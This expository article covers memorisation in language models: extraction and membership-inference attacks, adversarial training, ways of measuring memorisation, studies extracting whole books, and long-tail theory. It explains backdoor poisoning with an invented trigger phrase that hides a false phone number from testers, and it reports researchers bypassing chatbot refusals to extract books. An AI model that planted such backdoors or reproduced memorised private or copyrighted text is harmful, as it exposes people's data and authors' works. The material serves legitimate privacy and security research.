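# Memorisation in language models, its removal, and robustness to adversarial attack

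## Language models, training examples and three kinds of attack

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The weights mostly capture general patterns, such as grammar, common facts and the usual layout of an address, but they also store some particular details. Memorisation is the storage of a particular training example in the weights, beyond what general patterns would let the model predict. It matters because training text contains private details and copyrighted works, which a model can later reproduce. De-memorisation is any method that prevents, removes or suppresses this storage. Both can affect how well a model resists attack, though much of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers, which assign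 pictures to categories, rather than from language models.

Take an invented sentence from one web page in a training collection:

> Call Marta Ilves, the piano tuner in Harwick, on 555 0147.

### From text to loss

Before a model can process this sentence, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. "Piano" is probably one token and "Harwick" perhaps two, and we assume here that each digit is one token. A common method, byte-pair encoding, builds the vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which models with larger vocabularies memorised more of their training sequences, above all names, web addresses and uncommon phrases, which often became single tokens.

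Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Training needs no picking, because the training text already contains the correct next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

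$$\ell_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.99 gives 0.01. The training program calculates the gradient, the rate at which the average loss over a batch of text changes with each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers that loss.

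If every phone number in Harwick begins with 555, a model can predict those three digits from other people's numbers without training on Marta's sentence. The last four digits, 0147, follow no pattern, so a model that has not trained on the sentence should give each one a probability of about one in ten, and all four together about one in 10,000.

A small calculation shows what repetition does. Let each of the four positions have its own ten scores, one per digit and all equal at the start, and let each training step move every score by exactly its gradient. The score of the correct digit then rises by one minus its current probability, while the score of each wrong digit falls by its own probability. In the first step the correct digit gains 0.9 and the others lose 0.1 each, which lifts the correct digit's probability from 0.10 to 0.23. Further steps continue like this:

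| Training steps on the sentence | Probability of each correct digit | Loss per digit | Probability of all four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.46 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The probability of a single digit rises about ninefold over the ten steps, and the probability of the complete number about 6,000-fold. These figures come from a toy example. A real model uses the same weights for all its text and takes much smaller steps, and training on other sentences can undo the gain. But each repetition still pushes down the loss on these digits, and training uses the same loss function for a stranger's phone number as for a rule of grammar.

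### Three attackers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, what the attacker controls and knows, and the stage of the model's life cycle when the attack takes place. An attacker could target a model trained on Marta's sentence to learn the training data, make the model err on an altered input, or plant a hidden behaviour during training.

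In an extraction attack, the attacker needs only access to the finished model, and gets it to output memorised training text, word for word or nearly so. The usual test gives the model the opening of a training passage (the prefix) and checks whether it produces the text that followed in training (the suffix). For example, the prefix might be "Call Marta Ilves, the piano tuner in Harwick, on 555" and the suffix "0147". Xiong and colleagues report that in 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by prompting it with partial strings.

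Membership inference has a narrower aim: the attacker already holds the complete sentence and wants to decide whether it was in the training set. The answer matters little for a piano tuner's advertisement, but Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a patient's record in a study of a rare disease, where membership alone reveals something private. The simplest attack compares the model's loss on the text with a threshold and counts anything below it as a training example. This would work well in the toy calculation, since the loss on Marta's last four digits is 2.30 per digit without training and 0.12 after ten steps.

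In real text, a low loss is less reliable evidence that a model was trained on a passage, because some text is easy for any model to predict. The digits 555 have a low loss whether or not the sentence was in the training set, and a notice made up of stock phrases can look like a training example when it is not one. Xiong and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts the loss a separate reference model gives to the same text, so that the result reflects training rather than how predictable the text is. Another correction uses only the tokens with the highest loss, on the assumption that the model predicts even the hardest tokens in a memorised sequence with confidence. In Marta's sentence, those tokens would include the last four digits.

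An attacker who alters inputs takes one that the model handles correctly and changes it, usually slightly, until the model errs. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the attacker need not care what the training set contained. Most well-known adversarial examples are pictures. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which black and white stickers on road signs misled a sign classifier. Text can be altered in the same way. Suppose a classifier sorts notices into "advertisement" and "personal" and correctly labels Marta's notice an advertisement. If changing "Call Marta Ilves" to "Ring Marta Ilves" flips the label, the new sentence is an adversarial example. With a chatbot, the altered input is a prompt, and the error may be an output that the developer trained the model to withhold.

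A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute which change does the most damage. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. This restriction gives only limited protection, since recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or changes training examples, which can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first such attack in 2017, on image classifiers. They added a small patch to some of the training pictures and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class.

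Someone could attack Marta's number in a similar way by publishing many pages in which an odd phrase, say "Harwick of the nine bells", comes before her name and a false number. A model trained on these pages might complete ordinary prompts with 0147 but give the false number whenever the phrase is present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would find nothing wrong.

An attacker who uses a backdoor has to control some of the training data and also the input at the time of use. Vassilev and colleagues find no other attack in the literature that requires both. Controlling the training data may be the easier of the two. They cite research showing that an attacker with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use.

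### Training against altered inputs

The main defence against adversarial examples changes the training objective. In its ordinary form, as Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, write it, training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

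Here $x_i$ is an input, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for it and $y_i$ is the correct answer: a label for a classifier, the next token for a language model. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the largest loss that an alteration of limited size can reach:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

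The inner maximum is the loss from the most damaging alteration $\delta_i$ of size at most $\epsilon$. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to find those with the lowest average loss on these worst cases. The designer chooses how to measure size. For pictures, researchers often use the largest change to any single pixel or the Euclidean length of all the changes together. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, an $\epsilon$ of 8 under the single-pixel measure means that every pixel can change by up to 8 levels.

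The training program cannot try every alteration, so it calculates how the loss changes with each pixel and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds $\epsilon$, it replaces the picture with the nearest permitted one. It repeats these steps several times, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD), and then trains the model on the resulting picture with the correct label.

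The steps increase the model's loss, despite the word "descent". They also make training computationally intensive, since the program must construct new adversarial examples throughout. Weaker attacks would need less computation, but Vassilev and colleagues note that training against stronger attacks makes the model more resilient.

The small steps and the size limit are both hard to apply to text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no token lies a tenth of the way from "4" to "5", so a gradient step from one token usually lands on a point that isn't a token. The size limit is the harder problem, because an altered sentence has to keep its meaning or the original label may no longer be correct, and the number of changed characters is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Turning 0147 into 0148 changes one character but gives the caller the wrong number, while turning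 "Call" into "Ring" changes every letter of the word but keeps the message the same. Researchers who train a language model adversarially therefore have to decide what counts as a small change before they can define $\epsilon$, and the resulting defence depends on that decision.

Even for pictures, the protection is partial. Researchers measure it as robust accuracy, the share of adversarially altered test inputs that a model still gets right. In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) trained image classifiers with PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers labelled 81.34% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but their robust accuracy was 35.96%.

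Such a figure also depends on the attack used, because a weak attack makes any model look robust. Vassilev and colleagues describe how defences have repeatedly done well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. For instance, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 such defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

### Why one defence does not cover the others

A model that resists one of these attacks may not resist another. The adversarial training objective has no term for privacy, so a model can satisfy it while storing its training examples in detail. A model that never trained on Marta's sentence cannot have memorised it, but changing a word in the notice may still change the label the model gives it. Deleting her sentence from the training set does not remove the poisoned pages about the nine bells.

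Defences can also work against each other. Luo and Li cite earlier experiments in which adversarial training made models more vulnerable to membership inference, and others in which differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the trained model, weakened robustness. They saw the second effect in their own image classifiers. When they trained with PGD and a standard differential-privacy method together on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 35.96% to 23.94%. They acknowledge that no one has proved such a conflict is unavoidable.

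Limiting the influence of each training example also restricts what a few poisoned examples can do. Vassilev and colleagues list differential privacy among the proposed defences against targeted poisoning, which changes a model's predictions on a few chosen inputs. Differential privacy may reduce accuracy here too. They recommend that researchers test a new defence on several attributes at once, since a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

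Two unrelated methods are called "DeMem", which makes research on these trade-offs easy to misread. Kassem, Mahmoud and Saad introduced the first in 2023 to counter the extraction of memorised text from language models. It trains a model to continue a prefix with something other than the memorised suffix. Luo and Li released the second in December 2024 and revised the paper in August 2025. It applies to adversarially trained image classifiers and adds a penalty aimed at the training examples most exposed to membership inference. Because the methods address different attacks on different kinds of model, a good result for one is not evidence for the other.

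## What it means for a model to have memorised a text

Anyone who claims to have removed a text from a model needs a way to test whether the model had memorised it. Researchers use several tests, which give different results even on ordinary texts. A widely quoted speech, for example, can count as thoroughly memorised under one definition and barely memorised under another.

### The memorisation score

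Vitaly Feldman proposed the memorisation score in 2020, for classifiers. It is the probability that a model gets an example right when the example was in its training set, minus the same probability when it was not:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{\theta \sim A(S)}\big[f_\theta(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr_{\theta \sim A(S \setminus i)}\big[f_\theta(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the training set, and $S \setminus i$ is that set without example $i$. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the order of the examples. If 95 of 100 classifiers trained with an odd photograph of a boat label it correctly, but only 30 of 100 trained without it do, its score is 0.65. For an ordinary photograph of a boat, the counts might be 99 and 98, giving a score of 0.01, because the model can learn to label it from the other boats in the training set.

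For a language model, $x_i$ can be a prefix and $y_i$ its suffix. The score then isolates what one example contributed, but estimating it directly means training many models with and without that example. Researchers can do this with small image classifiers, but it takes too much compute with a large language model, so they usually test the finished model instead.

### Greedy and probabilistic extraction

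The usual extraction test uses greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) sets out the formal condition. A suffix $x$ is extractable if some prefix came before it in the training data and, at every position $i$,

$$x_i = \arg\max_{v} \; p_\theta(v \mid \text{prefix}, x_{<i})$$

where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary and $x_{<i}$ is the part of the suffix before position $i$. One wrong token anywhere means failure.

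Most chatbots don't decode greedily. They sample, so the same prompt can produce different continuations. Probabilistic extraction allows for this by calculating how likely the model is to produce the exact suffix, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p = \prod_{i} p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{prefix}, x_{<i})$$

If each token of a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.98, the whole suffix has a probability of $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36. At 0.90 per token, the figure drops to about 0.005. The chance of seeing a suffix with probability $p$ at least once in $n$ samples is $1 - (1-p)^n$, which passes one half after two samples for the first suffix and about 135 for the second. Greedy decoding produces both suffixes on the first attempt, since a token with a probability of 0.90 or more is always the most probable one. The greedy test therefore treats the two texts as equal,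 although an ordinary user would see the first far more often.

The greedy test can also miss a text that the model often reproduces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, an early open-weight model from Meta. The model produces the exact suffix with a probability of 0.1431, or about one time in seven. But greedy decoding produces a slightly different continuation, which has a probability of 0.1477, so the test counts the passage as not extracted.

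They count a suffix as extractable when its probability is at least 0.001. That is a demanding threshold for 50 tokens, because it requires a geometric mean of about 0.87 per token, and at most three tokens can have a probability as low as 0.1. Someone who has the weights can check this without generating text, by running the training text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, which the training loss also uses.

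The *Gatsby* example also shows how strict an exact match is. The greedy continuation was nearly right, and a reader or a court would hardly care about the difference. Cooper and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all continuations within five token edits of the true suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. There are too many of these continuations to check individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing just two tokens already gives more than a trillion. Estimating the total reliably by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

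Their alternative is a form of beam search. At each step, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens. It then adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that are within five edits of the original text. This sum can miss some continuations, but it is never higher than the true total, and computing it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the total probability is at least 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

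They then tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data:

| What counts as a match | Greedy decoding | Probability of at least 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact suffix | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Within five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

For the same model and text, the measured amount of memorisation varies about fourfold depending on the test. Rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia passages written after the model's training, so the looser tests were not simply counting guesses. The gap between strict and loose tests grew with model size. In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages met the threshold for Llama 2 70B only when near matches counted, compared with 76 for the 7B version. Many of the near matches differed from the original only trivially, such as by a space after a dash.

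### Memorisation in bits

Both forms of extraction need a cut-off, and a model can store part of a text without reaching it. In 2025, Morris and colleagues proposed a measure without a cut-off. They treat memorisation as compression and measure how many more bits the trained model saves in describing a text than a reference model with only the general patterns would.

A compressor that uses a model's predictions needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a text to which the model gives probability $p$. In practice, then, the memorised bits come to roughly

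$$\log_2 p_{\text{trained}}(x) - \log_2 p_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

with a minimum of zero. Take the last four digits of Marta Ilves's phone number. A model that has learned only general patterns gives them a probability of one in 10,000, which costs 13.3 bits. After the ten training steps of the toy calculation, the probability is 0.63 and the cost 0.7 bits, so the model has memorised about 12.6 bits. The predictable digits 555 add nothing. Adding up the bits over a whole training set gives an estimate of a model's capacity.

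The difficulty lies in the reference model. It should know everything general and nothing particular, and no real model fits that description exactly.

### Four awkward texts

A famous speech may appear thousands of times in a training set. A large model will often continue it word for word, so the speech is extractable by any of the tests above. But deleting one copy would change almost nothing, so each copy's memorisation score is close to zero. Only removing all the copies together would show how they affect the model. The number of bits counted as memorised depends on whether the reference model was also trained on the speech.

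Boilerplate passes the extraction test for a different reason. A model trained on hundreds of versions of the same cookie notice may complete a new company's notice exactly, even if that page was never in its training set. The output would look the same if the page had been in the training set, so it is impossible to tell from the match alone whether the model stored that page or only learned the general form of such notices. The score and the number of bits are both low for boilerplate.

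Marta's phone number, seen once, is a harder case. After one step of the toy calculation, each correct digit has a probability of 0.23 and each wrong digit about 0.085. Greedy decoding now gives 0147, and sampling gives it about three times in a thousand. The model has memorised about 4.9 bits. The memorisation score is nearly 1 if the model's output is the greedy one and about 0.003 if it is a sample, so it depends on how the software picks tokens even when the weights are the same. A real model takes smaller steps, and a number seen once may gain some probability without becoming the most likely continuation.

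The last difficult case is a text that the prompt itself contains. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages given in the prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model repeated both groups at the same rate. A model can copy a text from its prompt without having memorised it, so the score and the bits are zero even when the match is perfect.

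One published method searches for a prompt that is shorter than the target text and makes the model produce it, and counts success as memorisation. The method works on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. With the same model, Llama 2 13B, it also worked on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

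These cases involve memorisation, extraction, membership and knowledge, which are easy to confuse. Memorisation concerns a model's weights, and extraction concerns its output. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) defines extraction as reconstructing training text in what a model generates, and memorisation more broadly, to include text that can be reconstructed by examining the model in any way. Membership means only that a text was in the training set. A model can memorise only texts in that set, and far from all of them, so a failed extraction is no evidence that a text was absent. Knowing a fact does not depend on any particular text. A model that names Marta when someone asks for a piano tuner in Harwick may have learned this from a dozen pages and be unable to reproduce any of them.

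### When a match is evidence

The comparison that exposed the repeated passages works for other tests too. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, published in July 2026, Cooper and colleagues turn it into a general rule. They take controls, texts of the same kind that the model cannot have trained on, usually because they appeared later, and give them the same prompts and the same scoring as the text under test. With $N$ controls, they calculate

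$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

If the model had never trained on the text, the text's score should look like one more draw from the controls, and a very small $\hat p$ would be unlikely. With 5,000 controls, $\hat p$ is about 0.0002 for a text that scores higher than all of them. The researcher sets the threshold for $\hat p$ in advance, which limits how often the test wrongly classifies an unseen text as memorised. Anything that makes all the texts easier to produce, such as a prompt that gives away part of the answer or wording that is easy to predict, also raises the controls' scores.

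One test of this used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data, with 5,000 later passages as controls. When the suffixes were 10 tokens long, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of those from the training data, and the controls gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single control behind the 0.04% turned out to contain text that was in the training data. The shorter suffixes gave about ten times as many matches, but each match was weaker evidence of memorisation.

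The difference between the two rates estimates how common memorisation is in a group of texts. It resembles the memorisation score, but compares different texts on one model rather than the same text on models trained with and without it.

Length matters because a longer match is less likely to be a coincidence, but some short texts are also unlikely to be matched by chance. The last four digits of Marta's number are at most a tenth of the usual length, but a guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. A short match on a random number can therefore be stronger evidence of memorisation than a ten-token match on ordinary prose.

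To assess memorisation of single books, Cooper and colleagues paired a book from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later one by the same author. They removed quotations from older works from the later book, then used the highest probability the model gave any of its 50-token passages as the threshold. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was about $10^{-21}$, or an average of about 0.38 per token, and passages covering 68.5% of the book exceeded it. For *The Hunger Games*, the figure was 53.3%. Only one passage from *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, exceeded the threshold.

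Most of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ needs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A user could expect to extract about 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the comparison with controls and appears within a realistic number of attempts. A de-memorisation method could reduce the 12.3% to zero and leave much of the 68.5% unchanged.

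### Whole books from commercial models

Outsiders can't run such calculations on most commercial chatbots because they don't have access to the models' probabilities. The chatbots may also refuse to recite a copyrighted book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. The only text they supplied from each book was a short opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text on request, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their refusals.

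To count what came back, they looked for runs of matching words in the same order as in the book, joined runs separated by small differences, and discarded every passage shorter than 100 words. The share of the book that remained was their measure of recovery. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best run with each model gave:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation stage |
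|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The table doesn't rank the models by risk, because the settings differed from model to model, and it doesn't measure memorisation. GPT-4.1's 4.0% still amounts to some 3,200 words, but the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its weights may contain more of the book.

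Ahmed and colleagues included as a control a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. No model could continue it even for the first few lines. Given this result and the 100-word minimum, coincidence is a very poor explanation for the other results.

The runs on *A Game of Thrones* show the difference between knowing a story and memorising its text. GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the right characters and setting and much the same events, but it reproduced no passage long enough to count, so its recovery was zero.

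### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) led GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They trained the models to expand plot summaries into full text, then gave them summaries of passages from 81 other books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to bring out text by more than 30 unrelated authors, with some runs longer than 460 words.

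The percentage is the book memorisation coverage, meaning the share of the book's words that appeared in runs of at least five matching words across all the outputs. The researchers took 100 outputs for each passage and counted matches from anywhere in the book, but excluded five-word stretches that the prompt already contained.

In September, A. Feder Cooper, who co-wrote the extraction studies described above, published a detailed objection, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper disputes the coverage figure, but accepts that the runs of hundreds of words are genuine extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more.

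Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it memorisation. A match of five words, such as "two cups on the table", can easily be a coincidence. With 100 outputs for every passage, each model writes about 100 times the length of the book, which creates many chances for such coincidences. Cooper points out that, in the paper's own results, 24 combinations of book and model have coverage between 20% and 51% but no run longer than 20 words from the passage that an output was meant to reproduce.

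The summaries may also reveal the book's wording, because they keep the names, the events and their order. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book has the same eight words, they count as memorised. The removal step doesn't remove them, because the prompt never had five of them in a row.

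Running the entire procedure on books published after the models' training could show how much this matters. Cooper criticises Liu and colleagues for not doing so. They did fine-tune on machine-written stories, and took the much weaker extraction that followed as a sign that the summary task alone doesn't produce the effect. But GPT-4o still reached 19.4% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* in that experiment, compared with 6.3% before any fine-tuning, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. Cooper argues that if 19.4% coverage is treated as close to nothing in a control, it can't mean a fifth of a book elsewhere.

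What appears to be a later version of the paper supplies some of the missing figures, though without mentioning Cooper's note. For the models fine-tuned on Murakami, Liu and colleagues now break the coverage down by the length of the match:

| Length of the matching run | Share of all covered words |
|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% |

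Average coverage was 48.5%, so runs of 50 words or more account for roughly 3% of the text of a typical book. This supports Cooper's suspicion about the headline measure. Some books were far above the average, however. GPT-4o's coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was 91.9%, and runs of 50 words or more made up 68.9% of the book. For *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* the corresponding figure was 43.6%. Coincidence and plot summary cannot explain results like these.

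Two further checks don't settle whether the summaries leaked the books' wording to the model. Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a summary overlaps with its passage and the longest run that the model produces. But this check covers only the longest runs, which were never in doubt, and short runs make up most of the coverage. They also estimated a chance level by comparing books with outputs written for unrelated books, which gave an average coverage of 11.1%. The prompts for those outputs summarised other stories, so the model could not pick up the tested book's names and events from them. A chance level estimated from a book published after training would include that effect, but neither check uses such a book.

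Cooper also disputes the claim that the outputs could replace the books. Whether a copy can substitute for the original on the market is a separate legal question from memorisation and extraction. Here the matching fragments are scattered among other text, and a user would need the book itself to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs cost more than $11,000 for GPT-4o alone.

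## Why language models memorise

The toy calculation showed how training can store a detail such as Marta Ilves's phone number. It did not show whether a model could be just as accurate without storing the number, or why a real model stores one text and not another. The best-known argument that accurate models have to memorise comes from the theory of classifiers.

### The long-tail argument

Classifiers often label 95–100% of their training examples correctly but only 50–80% of new ones. To reach such high training accuracy, they must fit outliers and mislabelled examples, which no general pattern predicts. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argued that fitting these examples is necessary for the best achievable accuracy on new data, whereas standard theory treats it as a fault to avoid. The paper also introduced the memorisation score.

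The argument assumes that rare kinds of example make up much of the data. A class such as "bird" includes many kinds of example, such as different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these kinds are common and a great many are rare, and the rare ones form the long tail.

A further premise is that a classifier can't reliably label examples of a rare kind until it has trained on one, and that fitting that example improves its predictions for the rest.

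The last premise is that the training procedure isn't given the true frequency of each kind. A kind that appears once among $n$ training examples may make up about one in $n$ of all future inputs, in which case its label is worth storing, or it may never appear again. A procedure that skips the useless examples will also skip useful ones, so it has to fit both to get close to the best achievable accuracy.

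Suppose a classifier sorts notices into "advertisement" and "personal" after training on 1,000 of them. The notices fall into the kinds below. Each kind has one correct label, which can't be inferred from the labels of other kinds.

| Kind of notice | Number of kinds | Frequency of each kind | Share of all notices | Kinds expected exactly once in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 2.5% | 50% | 0 |
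| Uncommon | 250 | 0.1% | 25% | 92 |
| Very rare | 250,000 | 0.0001% | 25% | 250 |

About 342 kinds appear exactly once. The 92 uncommon ones account for 9.2% of future notices, and the 250 very rare ones for only 0.025%. A classifier that fits none of the 342 has to guess when these kinds come up again, and it is wrong half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 4.6 percentage points lower than that of a classifier that fits them all.

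Nearly all of that loss comes from the 92 uncommon kinds. If the training procedure could identify the other 250, it could ignore them and lose about 0.01 points. But each of the 342 appears in the training set as a single notice unlike any other, so the procedure can't tell the two groups apart. Fitting only a random half of the 342 would lose 2.3 points.

The general result has the same form:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} \;+\; \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong}$$

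Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. For the notices, $\tau_1$ is about 0.00027 and guessing gets 171 of the 342 wrong, which again gives 4.6 points. Feldman also worked out a more realistic case, with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of a kind is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples then appear only once. A ten-class classifier that doesn't fit them loses about 7 points, when the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

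Wrong labels reduce this loss of accuracy but don't remove it. If one in ten of the one-off notices has the wrong label, storing the label still gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Not fitting these notices now lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, while fitting them means storing about 34 wrong labels. When a mislabelled notice is one of many similar notices, the others reveal the correct label, so fitting the error is unnecessary and can do harm.

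The argument also requires some kinds to have a frequency close to one in $n$. If the tail consisted only of much rarer kinds, the training set would still contain hundreds of one-off notices, but ignoring them would barely increase the model's error on new data.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 classifiers, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave each picture a memorisation score by comparing the classifiers that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the pictures scored at least 0.3. Removing these from training lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6.

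That gap is small, but another of their results tests the theory more directly. They found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training picture raised the chance of labelling a particular test picture correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs covered 1,462 test pictures, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training picture. In most pairs the two pictures looked alike. As the theory predicts, memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples of each digit.

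### From labels to text

Only some of the theory's premises carry over to language models, which predict tokens rather than class labels. Text does have a long tail of rare names, places and phrases, and a training procedure can't distinguish a fact that appears once from a typing error that appears once. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) ran what they describe as the first empirical check of the theory on language tasks, and Li and colleagues count the results as support for it.

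But the theory only covers labels. Storing the fact that a notice is an advertisement takes one bit and doesn't require storing its wording. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to whole examples, using a simplified version of next-token prediction. In this task, each of many sources has its own random string of zeros and ones. A training example gives the name of a source and the opening of its string, cut off at a random point and with some digits flipped. The model has to predict the next digit.

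If the training set contains only one example from a source, a later question could concern any position in it, so the model has to store the whole example. That includes the flipped digits, because a single example doesn't show which digits those are. Brown and colleagues proved that any training method with near-optimal accuracy must store nearly all the information in a large group of one-off examples, whatever the type of model. More data reduces this need, because comparing several examples from the same source shows which digits are errors.

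Marta's number resembles these strings, with her name as the source, but most text is more predictable. A model that has learned how notices usually read can predict much of Marta's sentence without storing it. The proof assumes that different sources have nothing in common, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language. They expect a weaker result to hold wherever texts mix useful details with irrelevant ones and the training procedure can't separate them. Their theorem concerns information in the weights, so it doesn't show that an attacker could extract that information.

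The aim of near-optimal accuracy applies least well to language models. The classifiers Feldman set out to explain fit almost all their training labels, while language models reproduce only a small part of their training text. Even by the loosest test of OLMo 2 32B described earlier, under 3% of the Wikipedia passages were extractable. Li and colleagues also consider it unclear whether the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. Limited storage explains much of the difference between classifiers and language models.

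### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data so that they could apply their measure of memorisation in bits without relying on an imperfect reference model. They picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries exactly 11 bits and each 64-token sequence carries 704. No sequence helps predict another. If a trained model can be used to encode its training set in an average of fewer than 704 bits per sequence, the model must have stored the difference.

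They trained small models with GPT-2's design, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (individual weights), on larger and larger sets of sequences. The models memorised small sets completely. Once the sets passed a certain size, adding sequences no longer increased the total number of bits a model stored, and this maximum is the model's capacity.

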